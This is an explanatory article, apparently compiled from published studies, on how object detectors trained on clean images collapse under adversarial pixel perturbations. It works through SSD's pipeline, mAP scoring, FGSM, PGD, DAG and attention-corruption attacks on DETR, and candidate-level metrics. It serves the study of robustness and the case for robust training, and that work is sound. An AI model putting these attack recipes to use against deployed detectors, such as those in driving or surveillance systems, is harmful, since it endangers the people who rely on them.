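# How object detectors trained only on clean images fail under adversarial perturbation, and the case for robust training

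## What is an object detector, and what is an adversarial perturbation?

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Each entry has a class name such as "horse" or "person", a confidence score, and the coordinates of a rectangular box around the object. Surveillance systems and self-driving cars depend on detectors. Most detectors today are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations. Engineers set the parameters of these operations by training the network on hand-labelled photographs.

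An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image's pixels computed to make such a network give a wrong output. Noise, blur and bad weather also degrade images, but they aren't designed to cause errors. A perturbation can be too small to change how a person would describe the image. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that deep image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image, fail on such images. Within a few years, other researchers found the same for detectors.

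A standard detector is trained only on unaltered ("clean") images, while a robust detector is trained or built to keep working on perturbed images.

### One image through SSD

*SSD* (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) described a one-stage detector, which produces every box and score in a single pass through the network. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify each one. SSD is old for the field, but robustness researchers still test on it, as *LipSSD* (2026) does.

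A photograph of a rider on a horse, scaled to 300 by 300 pixels, first passes through the base network, or backbone. In SSD this is VGG-16, an image classification network, with its final classifying layers removed. Each layer slides small filters over its input and outputs how strongly each filter responds at each position. The result is a feature map, a grid in which every cell holds a few hundred numbers about one region of the photograph. Liu and colleagues added further layers that produce progressively smaller grids, and SSD makes its predictions from six grids, ranging from 38 by 38 cells to a single cell. It uses the finer grids to detect small objects and the coarser ones to detect large objects. The base network takes about 80% of the computing time, and the class scores and boxes both depend on its features.

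SSD places four or six fixed rectangles of different shapes over the centre of every cell. These 8,732 prior boxes (Liu and colleagues call them default boxes) are the same for every image. For each prior box, small filters compute one score per class, with "background" as an extra class, and four corrections that turn the prior box into a predicted box. With twenty object classes, the filters compute 25 numbers per prior box and roughly 218,000 for the photograph.

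Two of the corrections shift the prior box's centre by a fraction of the box's width and height, and the other two rescale the width and height on a logarithmic scale. If a prior box is 100 pixels wide, a horizontal correction of 0.1 moves its centre 10 pixels to the right, and a width correction of 0.2 multiplies its width by $e^{0.2}$, to about 122 pixels.

Most of the 8,732 predictions cover grass and sky, and many of the rest are near-copies of one another around the horse. The last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes most of them. SSD first drops every box that scores below 0.01. Then, for each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes all others that overlap it by more than 0.45 (on the overlap measure defined below), and repeats this with the next box that remains. It keeps at most 200 detections. These thresholds are conventions, and *Fluently Lying* (2026) gives the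 defaults for the YOLO family of detectors as 0.25 for score and 0.65 for overlap. Because NMS ranks boxes by class score, a corrupted score can cause it to delete a correctly placed box.

### What standard training minimizes

In each training photograph, a person has recorded the class and box of every object, which together are called the ground truth. SSD's training procedure matches each ground-truth box to the prior box that overlaps it most, and to any other prior box with an overlap above 0.5. The detector learns to predict the object's class and the corrections that turn the prior box into the object's box for each matched prior box, and "background" for each unmatched one. Because unmatched boxes vastly outnumber matched ones, the training loss includes only the unmatched boxes with the highest loss, at most three for each matched box.

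Two losses measure the errors. The classification loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. The localization loss covers matched boxes only and compares the predicted corrections with the required ones, growing quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones. SSD adds the two with equal weight and divides by the number of matched boxes. Zhang and Wang (2019), in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*, the study that first set out to train robust detectors, write the standard objective in a form that, spelled out over the whole dataset, is

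$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,\{y_k,b_k\})\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{loss}_{cls}(f_\theta(x),\{y_k,b_k\})+\mathrm{loss}_{loc}(f_\theta(x),\{y_k,b_k\})\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the detector with parameters $\theta$, $x$ is an image, $y_k$ and $b_k$ are the class and box of its $k$-th object, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

Every $x$ in that average is an original photograph or a cropped, mirrored or mildly recoloured copy, since SSD's training includes such variations. The formula has no term for the loss at $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is a small change chosen to make the detector fail. Two detectors could therefore have the same training loss even if changing pixels by a few grey levels could make only one of them fail on every training image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this point about classifiers in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial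 Examples*, writing that standard supervised training "does not specify" that the resulting function should resist adversarial examples.

This omission in the objective doesn't prove that standard detectors fail, because training on clean images might still make them stable near those images. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that for classifiers it often doesn't. Whether it does for detectors has to be measured.

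### How researchers score a detector

Scoring begins with the overlap between a predicted box and a true one, measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't touch, and even modest shifts lower it considerably. Suppose the true box is 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far right and 10 too low. They share 80 × 90 = 7,200 square pixels and together cover 20,000 − 7,200 = 12,800, so the IoU is 0.56. Another five pixels of error in each direction would lower it to 0.47.

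A detection usually counts as correct when its class is right and its IoU with an object of that class is at least 0.5. A second box on the same object counts as an error. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects that it finds. Both depend on how low a confidence score one is willing to accept, and average precision (AP) removes that choice by going through all the cut-offs in turn. Say that a test set contains four horses and that a detector returns five horse boxes, ranked here by score:

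| Boxes accepted | Latest box | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 2 | correct | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 | wrong | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 4 | correct | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 5 | wrong | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The next step replaces each precision value with the highest one found at that recall or any greater recall. AP is the area under the resulting curve, here 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth horse, which the detector never found, adds nothing to the area. As *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision* (2016) explains, the 2007 edition of the PASCAL VOC benchmark approximates the area by averaging precision at eleven evenly spaced recall levels, while the 2012 edition uses the exact area. The eleven-point average for the horses is 0.68.

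Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, usually on a scale of 0 to 100, and AP50 is mAP with the IoU threshold set at 0.5. mAP is computed on the final detections, after NMS. Zhang and Wang also took measurements before NMS on the foreground candidates, which are the predictions whose prior boxes overlap a real object with an IoU above 0.5.

Nearly all the numbers come from two datasets. PASCAL VOC, which Everingham, Eslami and colleagues review in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, consists of Flickr photographs with boxes around every object of twenty classes. Detectors are usually tested on the 4,952 images in its 2007 test set. MS-COCO, which Lin, Maire and colleagues introduced in *Microsoft COCO* (2014), has 328,000 images of cluttered everyday scenes, and detector tests use 80 of its object classes. COCO is much harder. At the 0.5 threshold, Zhang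 and Wang's standard SSD reached an mAP of 72.1 on clean VOC images and 39.8 on clean COCO images.

### What the attacker may change, and how

A digital image stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$, is the largest change the attacker may make to any of them:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i |\delta_i|\le \epsilon, \qquad x+\delta\in[0,255]^n$$

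A 300 by 300 image has 270,000 such values, and the attacker may change all of them at once.

Zhang and Wang use a budget of 8, about 3% of the range, so a mid-grey value of 128 can end up anywhere from 120 to 136. If every value moves by the full 8, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image fidelity, is $10\log_{10}(255^2/8^2)\approx 30$ decibels, in line with the figure they quote. On a screen this looks like faint grain, easiest to see in smooth areas such as sky. They describe the changes at this budget as noticeable but "not very severe". Much smaller changes can fool an image classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues used a perturbation the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image to change the label that GoogLeNet gave a photograph.

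The budget roughly approximates whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a whole photograph one pixel to the left would change the pixels at sharp edges by more than any small budget allows, but nobody would notice. Mądry and colleagues use the limit and say that richer notions of visual similarity still need study.

Finding a harmful $\delta$ takes the same tools as training. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the pixels to raise it. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients for training, also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues uses that gradient once:

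$$x^{adv}=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Each value goes up or down by the whole budget, whichever direction raises the loss $L$ (here $y$ stands for the ground truth). No perturbation within the budget could do more damage if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. In a deep network it is only roughly linear, and only nearby, so a stronger attack takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent (PGD):

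$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips every value to within $\epsilon$ of the original image and to the range 0 to 255. With $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=2$, a value of 128 can rise to 136 in four steps. A fifth step would raise it to 138, so the projection returns it to 136. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the next step lowers the value, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make. Attackers often start PGD from a random point within the budget and run it several times.

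To test how close PGD comes to the worst possible perturbation, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence comes from classifiers of small images (handwritten digits and the 32-pixel pictures of the CIFAR10 dataset). A detector differs in having thousands of outputs and two losses, so applying the conjecture to detectors is only a reasonable guess.

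The two losses also give the attacker a choice. A classification attack raises only the classification loss, and a localization attack raises only the box-regression loss. Attacks differ as well in what the attacker knows and which part of the image is open to change:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute its gradients directly.
- In a transfer attack, which *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) groups with the black-box attacks, the attacker lacks that access, computes the perturbation on some other network and hopes that it works on the target too.
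- In a patch attack, the attacker changes only one region of the image but may change it as much as they like, which makes it possible to print the pattern and carry it about; the patches in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) make the boxes around the people wearing them disappear.

The robustness gap is a detector's score on clean images minus its score on the same images under attack. If an attack took Zhang and Wang's standard SSD from 72.1 mAP to 20, the gap would be 52.1 points. *Fluently Lying* divides the loss by the clean score instead, which would give a relative drop of 72%. Either figure applies only to the detector, dataset, attack and budget used to measure it, and a weak attack will make any detector look robust. A poor detector can also have a small gap, because one that scores 10 on clean images has only 10 points to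 lose, so a gap is hard to interpret without the clean score.

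## How far does a detector trained on clean images fall under attack?

An attacker who has a standard detector's parameters and is allowed to change every pixel can remove almost all of its average precision. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) made one of the earliest measurements of this on a full test set when they attacked Faster R-CNN in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*.

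### Dense Adversary Generation and the shuffling control

An attack on an image classifier has to change only one label. Faster R-CNN classifies a few hundred proposed regions and can still find an object if it classifies one well-placed region correctly, so an attack on it has to change the labels of many overlapping regions at once.

The algorithm of Xie and colleagues, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), starts by pairing every class with a randomly chosen wrong class. It draws a new pairing for each image, so all the horses in one photograph might be steered towards "bus". It then looks for a perturbation $r$ that lowers

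$$L=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[f_{l_n}(x+r,t_n)-f_{l'_n}(x+r,t_n)\big]$$

Here $t_n$ is the $n$-th region, $l_n$ its true class, $l'_n$ the wrong class paired with it, and $f_c$ the network's raw score for class $c$. The sum falls when the true classes' scores drop or the wrong classes' scores rise. It doesn't include box coordinates, so DAG attacks only classification.

In each iteration, DAG finds the regions the network still classifies correctly, adds up their gradients, rescales the result so that no pixel value changes by more than 0.5, and adds it to the image. It stops when no correctly classified region is left, or after 150 iterations.

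The detector proposes new regions for the perturbed image and may classify them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore attacked many more regions than the detector normally uses. They raised the NMS overlap threshold in the proposal stage from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals from about 300 to about 3,000 per image. They kept the proposals that overlapped a real object with an IoU above 0.1 and for which the detector's confidence in that object's class was also above 0.1. Almost any box the detector might propose later is then within a few pixels of one that DAG has already attacked, and the error usually carries over. The mAP they measured fell as the proposals became denser.

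The four detectors tested on the VOC 2007 test set use ZFNet or VGG-16 as their base network, and the years indicate which VOC images each detector was trained on.

| Faster R-CNN version | Clean mAP | mAP under DAG | mAP with the perturbation shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFNet, 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
| ZFNet, 2007 and 2012 | 61.07 | 1.95 | 60.94 |
| VGG-16, 2007 | 69.14 | 5.92 | 68.68 |
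| VGG-16, 2007 and 2012 | 72.07 | 3.36 | 71.97 |

The last column is a control. Xie and colleagues randomly shuffled the rows and columns of each perturbation and added the result to the same photograph, averaging over three shuffles. A shuffled perturbation contains the same pixel changes in different places, but it lowered the detectors' mAP by less than half a point. The amount of change therefore can't explain the collapse, which depends on how the changes are arranged.

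DAG's perturbations were very small. The attack sets no fixed limit on their size, and 150 iterations could in principle change a pixel value by 75, but it needed an average of 47 iterations for the ZFNet version trained on 2007 images and 41 for the VGG-16 version. The root-mean-square change in a pixel's colour over the image was only 0.4 to 0.7 grey levels. By the same measure, changing all three colour values of every pixel by 8 gives nearly 14.

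Because DAG's perturbations are so faint, its control doesn't show whether random noise at a budget of 8 would do damage by itself. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, tested this on two transformer-based detectors. They used COCO's main score, which averages mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and so is well below AP50. Random noise at a budget of 8 lowered DETR-R50 from 42.1 to 39.9 and DINO-Swin-L from 56.8 to 56.2. An optimized perturbation at the same budget lowered them to 0.97 and 1.44.

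More clean training data doesn't seem to help either. In the table, both networks trained on two years of images scored higher on clean photographs than their single-year counterparts, but lower under attack. With only two pairs, and differences under attack of just 1.7 and 2.6 points, this is weak evidence that extra clean data makes a detector more fragile, but somewhat better evidence that it won't fix the problem.

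### The standard SSD at a fixed budget

Zhang and Wang put DAG and three other attacks under a common budget of 8 and ran them against their standard SSD. They had trained it from scratch on about 16,000 VOC images. On the VOC 2007 test set, at the 0.5 IoU threshold, it scored:

| Attack, budget 8 | mAP |
|---|---|
| None | 72.1 |
| Classification attack | 1.5 |
| Localization attack | 0.0 |
| DAG | 0.3 |
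| RAP | 6.6 |

The robustness gap is between 65.5 and 72.1 points, depending on the attack. The localization attack does the most damage, although it does not target class scores. Average precision counts a badly placed box as wrong even if its label is correct, so an attack can lower the score just by moving every box far enough.

Robust Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) is a 2018 attack on the proposal stage of two-stage detectors. Its loss combines a classification term with a localization term. RAP did the least harm of the attacks here, which may be because SSD has no proposal stage, but it still removed 91% of SSD's clean score.

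Zhang and Wang then varied the number of PGD steps while holding the budget at 8. Under both the classification and the localization attack, the standard detector's mAP fell quickly over the first few steps and approached zero as more were added. A one-step test can therefore make a standard detector look much more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, for example, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) report that DETR-R50 scored 42.0 on clean COCO images. A single FGSM step of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale, or about 8 grey levels, cut this to 32.7, and a single step of about 26 grey levels cut it to 18.8. Ten PGD steps that stayed within 10 grey levels did more damage than either, cutting the score to 9.5 or 7.0, depending on the step size.

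Even a small budget can remove most of a standard detector's accuracy. With 20 steps, Zhang and Wang's standard detector dropped from about 72 mAP to about 4 at a budget of 2, the smallest they tried. That budget changes pixel values by less than 1% of their range and gives a peak signal-to-noise ratio of at least 42 decibels, compared with 30 at a budget of 8. The decline must begin below 2, so their curve, which covers budgets of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, doesn't show where it starts.

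Changing the base network or the detector hardly affected the scores under attack. Zhang and Wang replaced VGG-16 with ResNet-50 and DarkNet-53, and attacked three other one-stage detectors (RFB, FSSD and YOLOv3). At a budget of 8 on VOC, all these standard detectors scored between 0.1 and 0.5 mAP under DAG and between 7.6 and 8.8 under RAP. The three other detectors are similar to SSD in age and general design, so this is a narrow sample.

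On COCO, 20 steps of RAP, again at a budget of 8, reduced the standard SSD's score from 39.8 to 2.8. This 37.0-point drop is smaller than the 65.5-point drop under RAP on VOC only because the clean score was lower on COCO. The relative loss is 93%, slightly more than on VOC.

### What the detector reports instead

Zhang and Wang also showed the standard SSD's output under a 20-step classification attack. At a budget of 2, the detector makes three kinds of error. Some boxes stay roughly in place but change label, as in an example involving a dining table. Other boxes disappear, including those around a horse and a person. The detector also reports objects that don't exist, such as a chair, with boxes that match none of the main objects in the picture. Raising the budget to 8 changes the output again and adds a potted plant.

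These errors affect average precision (AP) differently. A changed label counts twice, as a missed object in the true class and as a false detection in the wrong one. A vanished object lowers recall. An invented object lowers precision only for detections ranked at or below it, so AP doesn't change if the invented object scores lower than every correct box in its class.

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) reports how much damage each kind of error does across a dataset, using an attack called TOG that has a separate version for each goal. The target was the YOLOv3 model that TOG's developers had used, which has a mAP of 78.72 on clean images. The version that invents objects lowered mAP to 37.09, and the one that makes objects vanish lowered it to 17.22. Relabelling objects lowered it to 20.53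 when TOG aimed for the second most probable class and to 16.44 when it aimed for the least probable. The version with no specified goal, which can cause any mixture of errors, lowered mAP to 1.88, doing more overall damage than any version limited to one kind of error.

Winter and colleagues also separated localization errors from classification errors. They computed average precision with all classes merged into one, to measure whether the detector finds objects at all, and the share of real objects that it both finds and labels correctly. EBAD, an attack designed to change labels, lowered YOLOv3's merged score by 19.5% and its share of correctly labeled objects by 51.0%. OSFD, which distorts the network's internal features without aiming for a particular error, lowered them by 93.5% and 70.2%. The detector mostly fails to locate objects under OSFD, but under EBAD it still locates most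 of them and mislabels many.

Some harmful attacks reduce mAP only slightly. *PhantomSponges* computes a single perturbation for all images, designed to create enough false objects to slow down the NMS step while preserving the real detections. Under this attack, YOLOv3 lost only 16.0% of its clean mAP of 75.8. The delay could still harm a system that needs its detector to respond quickly.

### Newer convolutional detectors

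Clean accuracy has improved a great deal since SSD and YOLOv3. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, checked whether robustness had improved too. They ran PGD for 20 steps, each a quarter of the budget, after finding that this step size did more damage than a tenth, a half or the whole of the budget. Besides classification and localization attacks, they used a combined attack that raises both losses and weights objects to account for class imbalance within an image.

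They used SSD and Faster R-CNN for the VOC tests. On COCO they added FCOS, a one-stage detector that predicts boxes from points and has no prior boxes, and DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector. All the COCO detectors had ResNet-50 as their base network. These are the AP50 scores after standard training:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Clean | Classification attack | Localization attack | Combined attack |
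|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | VOC, 8 | 76.2 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Faster R-CNN | VOC, 8 | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, 4 | 62.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| FCOS | COCO, 4 | 60.9 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 1.4 |
| DN-DETR | COCO, 4 | 61.9 | 0.2 | 6.4 | 0.5 |

The Faster R-CNN here is a stronger detector than the ones Xie and colleagues attacked. It works at a higher resolution than SSD and combines features from several scales. On VOC, it beat SSD by about four points on clean images but did worse than SSD under every attack.

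The attacks in the COCO rows use half the perturbation budget, with steps of a single grey level, but the scores are about as low. Even for large objects, the classification attack reduced Faster R-CNN's result on the stricter COCO score from 52.6 to 0.1, FCOS's from 54.4 to 1.1 and DN-DETR's from 62.0 to 0.2.

Zhang and Wang found the localization attack the more damaging of the two on SSD, at 0.0 against 1.5, but Li and colleagues found the opposite on SSD, FCOS and DN-DETR. Li and colleagues started their SSD from a base network pre-trained on another dataset, and they probably used a smaller step size, since they report that earlier studies set the step equal to the whole budget. Either difference could explain the conflict. I wouldn't read much into the ranking of the two losses, but anyone testing a detector should try both.

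Winter and colleagues add a detector with a transformer as its base network, Mask R-CNN with Swin. They trained every detector on COCO and tested it on VOC 2007 at the 0.5 threshold. When they computed OSFD's perturbations on the target detector itself, YOLOv3 lost 91.3% of its mAP, Faster R-CNN lost 95.7%, and Mask R-CNN lost 99.4%, falling from 86.9, the highest clean score of the three, to about 0.5.

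*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) reports attacks on several sizes of YOLOv8. The larger versions, such as YOLOv8x, resisted the attacks better than the smaller ones. The paper measures how often the attacks succeed, which can't be converted into a fall in mAP.

### Attacks on detection transformers

A detection transformer such as DETR has no prior boxes or NMS, which are among the parts that earlier attacks exploited. A convolutional base network still produces a feature map, but the detector treats each cell as an item in a sequence. An encoder lets every position gather information from the others, and a decoder turns the result directly into a set of detections. Because each position can draw on the whole image, faint local changes might matter less.

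The results of Nazeri and colleagues give little support to that hope. They attacked four versions of DETR, covering two base networks, each with and without a modification that gives a finer feature map. On COCO, ten PGD steps within 10 grey levels lowered the detectors' scores from 42.0–44.9 to 6.0–9.5. After they retrained the detectors on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes, PGD lowered the scores on 1,871 of its images from 35.2–38.3 to 2.3–4.8.

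They then wrote an attack specifically for DETR. It minimizes the squared size of the perturbation instead of fixing a pixel budget, and adds terms that reward wrong classes and badly placed boxes. It applies the box terms at the decoder's intermediate layers as well as at its output. On COCO, the attack cut the score of the version with the larger base network and finer feature map from 44.9 to 3.4, and its changes were less visible than PGD's. On KITTI, it did less damage than PGD.

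Nazeri and colleagues plotted the encoder's attention for a sample image. The highlighted region covered the whole object when the image was clean and shrank under attack. Jayasundara and colleagues made this side effect the goal of an attack.

In DETR, each of several parallel "heads" in an encoder layer computes a table of numbers $Z$, with one row and one column for every position. A softmax turns each row into weights that add up to 1:

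$$Z=\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}},\qquad A=\mathrm{softmax}(Z)$$

The matrices $Q$ and $K$ are two learned transformations of the features, and $d_h$ is the number of features per head. Row $t$ of $A$ gives how much position $t$ draws from every other position. If a cell on the horse's flank normally draws on the cells covering the head and legs, its row has large weights for those cells.

The attack begins by running the detector on the clean image and noting the positions inside the boxes that score above 0.5. For those positions it constructs a corrupted version $Z^{*}$ of each row, and then searches for a perturbation that makes the real rows match:

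$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\frac{1}{n_h|O|}\sum_{m=1}^{n_h}\sum_{t\in O}\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big(Z^{(m)}_{ts}(x+\delta)-Z^{*(m)}_{ts}\Big)^2$$

Here $O$ is the set of chosen positions, $n_h$ the number of heads and $S$ the number of positions in the image. The objective contains no detection loss, and the attacker doesn't need the ground truth because the boxes come from the detector's output on the clean image.

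Jayasundara and colleagues tried four kinds of corruption. Dispersion sets a whole row to zero, so a position draws equally on everything in the image. Re-ranking reverses the order of the values, permutation shuffles them, and peak-suppression puts the highest value where the lowest was and flattens the rest. With a budget of 8 and ten steps of size 2, DETR-R50's score fell from 42.1 on clean images to 0.97 under dispersion, 1.28 under re-ranking, 2.58 under permutation and 2.48 under peak-suppression.

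They also attacked detectors of the DINO family, in which each position draws on only a few sampled points. The same attack works there when applied to the weights of those points. The table compares their results with dispersion to those of AFOG, a 2025 attack that raises a detection loss and learns which parts of the image to concentrate on. Both attacks used the same budget and number of steps, but the AFOG figures are those its developers published.

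| Detector | Parameters (millions) | Clean mAP | AFOG | Attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 76.0 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 219.0 | 55.4 | 3.9 | 3.98 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 217.2 | 56.8 | 7.3 | 4.73 |
| DINO, InternImage | 241.0 | 56.9 | 7.3 | 5.75 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 228.9 | 58.5 | 7.3 | 4.12 |
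| DINO, EVA | 1,037.2 | 62.1 | 12.2 | 11.56 |

Dispersion isn't the best choice for every model. Re-ranking lowered the Swin-L version of DINO to 1.44, so some of the other DINO scores might also fall further under a different corruption. As with SSD, a budget of 8 is more than the attack needs. At a budget of 2, it left DETR-R50 with a lower score than AFOG did at 8.

Jayasundara and colleagues show that attention is an effective target, but I think their evidence falls short of their conclusion that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself. Attacking attention beats AFOG by a factor of four or more on the two DETR models, but the two attacks perform about equally on ConvNeXt and EVA. If attention were the main source of the weakness, I would expect attacking it directly to have a more consistent advantage. The perturbation also has to pass through the base network before it reaches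 the encoder, and it can corrupt the features on the way. SSD and FCOS have no such encoder and still collapse.

EVA, with over a billion parameters, kept 19% of its clean score, more than any other model in the table. This and the YOLOv8 result could mean that size helps a little, but the share kept doesn't rise steadily with size among the other DINO models. The 48-million-parameter version kept 8.5% and the 229-million one 7.0%. EVA also has a different base network from the rest, and ten steps may not be enough to find the worst perturbation for it.

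### Why the scores can't be ranked across studies

These figures are not all directly comparable. For example, an SSD that scores 1.5 under attack is not necessarily more robust than a DETR that scores 0.97, because the SSD figure is AP50 on VOC and the DETR figure is COCO's AP averaged over ten IoU thresholds. Even without an attack, a Faster R-CNN scores only 40.5 on that average, compared with 62.2 on AP50.

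The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ also means different things in different attacks. Winter and colleagues found that it strictly limits the final perturbation in the EBAD attack but limits only each step in CAA. OSFD with $\epsilon=5$ produced changes of up to 7. In Nazeri and colleagues' PGD attack, $\epsilon$ is the step size, and a separate limit of 10 grey levels applies.

Attacks also differ in their goals. *Fluently Lying* uses an attack that aims to lower the sum of all detection confidences, taking ten steps, each a quarter of the budget, on the first 1,000 COCO validation images. Such an attack pushes the detector to miss objects, whereas DAG pushes it to mislabel them.

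None of this casts much doubt on the collapse itself, which recurs across datasets, budgets and detector designs whenever an iterative attack is designed to cause general failure. A more serious qualification is that white-box scores normally assume the perturbed pixels reach the network exactly as the attack computed them. Winter and colleagues show that scores can depend heavily on this assumption. They ran AFOG on DETR with changes of up to 30 grey levels, on VOC images that the attack had first resized. DETR's score fell from 80.3 mAP on clean images to 13.23. When they resized the same perturbed images to their original dimensions before running the detector, it scored 66.56.

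## How are accuracy and IoU measured on foreground candidates?

An attack can bring mAP to zero by ruining either the labels or the boxes, so a fall in mAP doesn't show which went wrong. To find out how attacking the labels affects the boxes, and vice versa, Zhang and Wang scored the two separately on the foreground candidates, before NMS.

### Choosing the candidates

Of SSD's 8,732 predictions per image, Zhang and Wang keep those whose prior box has an IoU above 0.5 with at least one ground-truth box. If $d_i$ is the $i$-th prior box and $b_k$ the $k$-th ground-truth box, the candidate set is

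$$C=\Big\{\,i:\ \max_k \mathrm{IoU}(d_i,b_k)>0.5\,\Big\}$$

The paper describes each foreground candidate as having a "relative clean input" for both classification and localization. One object fills much of the region under the prior box, so there is a correct label and a nearby box to predict. A prior box that covers mostly grass and the tip of a horse's tail has no such label or nearby box.

Very few predictions pass this test. Given the box sizes and spacing that Liu and colleagues report for SSD, 17 of the 8,732 prior boxes qualify for a 100 by 100 pixel object in the exact centre of a 300 by 300 image. Nine are squares about 82 pixels wide from the 19 by 19 grid. The other eight are squares from the 10 by 10 grid, four about 113 pixels wide and four about 136. The rest are too small, too large, too elongated or too far from the object.

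SSD's training selects boxes in nearly the same way, but it also matches every object to the prior box that overlaps it most, even if the overlap is small. SSD's smallest prior boxes on VOC cover 900 square pixels, so an object smaller than 450 square pixels (about 21 by 21) can't reach an IoU of 0.5 with any of them. SSD still trains on such objects, but they add no candidates to Zhang and Wang's scores.

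The selection depends only on the prior boxes, which have fixed positions, and the ground-truth boxes, which come from human annotators. An attack on the pixels can therefore change the detector's predictions for the 17 candidates but not the selection itself. Any difference between the clean and attacked scores comes from changed predictions.

This convenience depends on prior boxes, which DETR and FCOS don't have. During training, DETR pairs predictions with objects according to the predicted classes and boxes, which an attack can change. To adapt the candidate scores to DETR, one could record the pairing on the clean image and reuse it on the attacked one. The second stage of Faster R-CNN has a similar problem, because it starts from proposals that the network computes from the image.

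### The two formulas

Let $k(i)$ be the object that prior box $i$ overlaps most, $y_{k(i)}$ its true class, $\hat p_i(c)$ the probability the detector gives to class $c$ (with background as one of the classes), and $\hat b_i$ the predicted box. The candidate scores are then

$$\mathrm{Accuracy}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_c \hat p_i(c)=y_{k(i)}\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{Average\ IoU}=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C}\mathrm{IoU}\big(\hat b_i,\,b_{k(i)}\big)$$

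The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the most probable class is the true one and 0 otherwise.

Accuracy ignores where the predicted box is. Zhang and Wang describe this as reducing detection to a classification problem with several labels per image. Average IoU ignores the label, which reduces detection to finding objects of any kind. If the detector places a box perfectly around a horse but labels it "cow", that candidate scores 1 for IoU and 0 for accuracy.

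Zhang and Wang define the scores in words but leave some details open. The formulas above settle two of them in the simplest way, by assigning a prior box that overlaps several objects to the one it overlaps most and by weighting every candidate equally. An object with 17 candidates therefore affects the result more than an object with three. Averaging within each object first would give somewhat different numbers.

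### A worked example

Suppose a horse occupies a box of 100 by 100 pixels and has four candidates. To keep the arithmetic simple, every predicted box also measures 100 by 100 and is off only to the right, by $s$ pixels. The shared area is then $100(100-s)$ and the combined area $100(100+s)$, so

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{100-s}{100+s}$$

The table gives invented predictions for a clean image and for the same image under attack.

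| Candidate | Clean shift | Clean IoU | Clean label | Attacked shift | Attacked IoU | Attacked label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.90 | horse | 10 | 0.82 | horse |
| 2 | 5 | 0.90 | horse | 20 | 0.67 | cow |
| 3 | 10 | 0.82 | horse | 40 | 0.43 | cow |
| 4 | 20 | 0.67 | horse | 50 | 0.33 | background |
| **Score** | | **0.82** | **4/4** | | **0.56** | **1/4** |

Average IoU falls from 0.82 to 0.56, and accuracy from 1 to 0.25.

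Selecting candidates by their predicted boxes would hide much of this damage. Under attack, only the first two predicted boxes still overlap the horse by more than 0.5. If the other two were excluded, average IoU would seem to fall only from 0.82 to 0.74, and accuracy only to 1/2. The average could never go below 0.5, however far the attack moved the boxes, because any box whose IoU fell below 0.5 would be excluded. A minimum confidence score would cause a similar problem by removing objects that the attack had caused the detector to miss.

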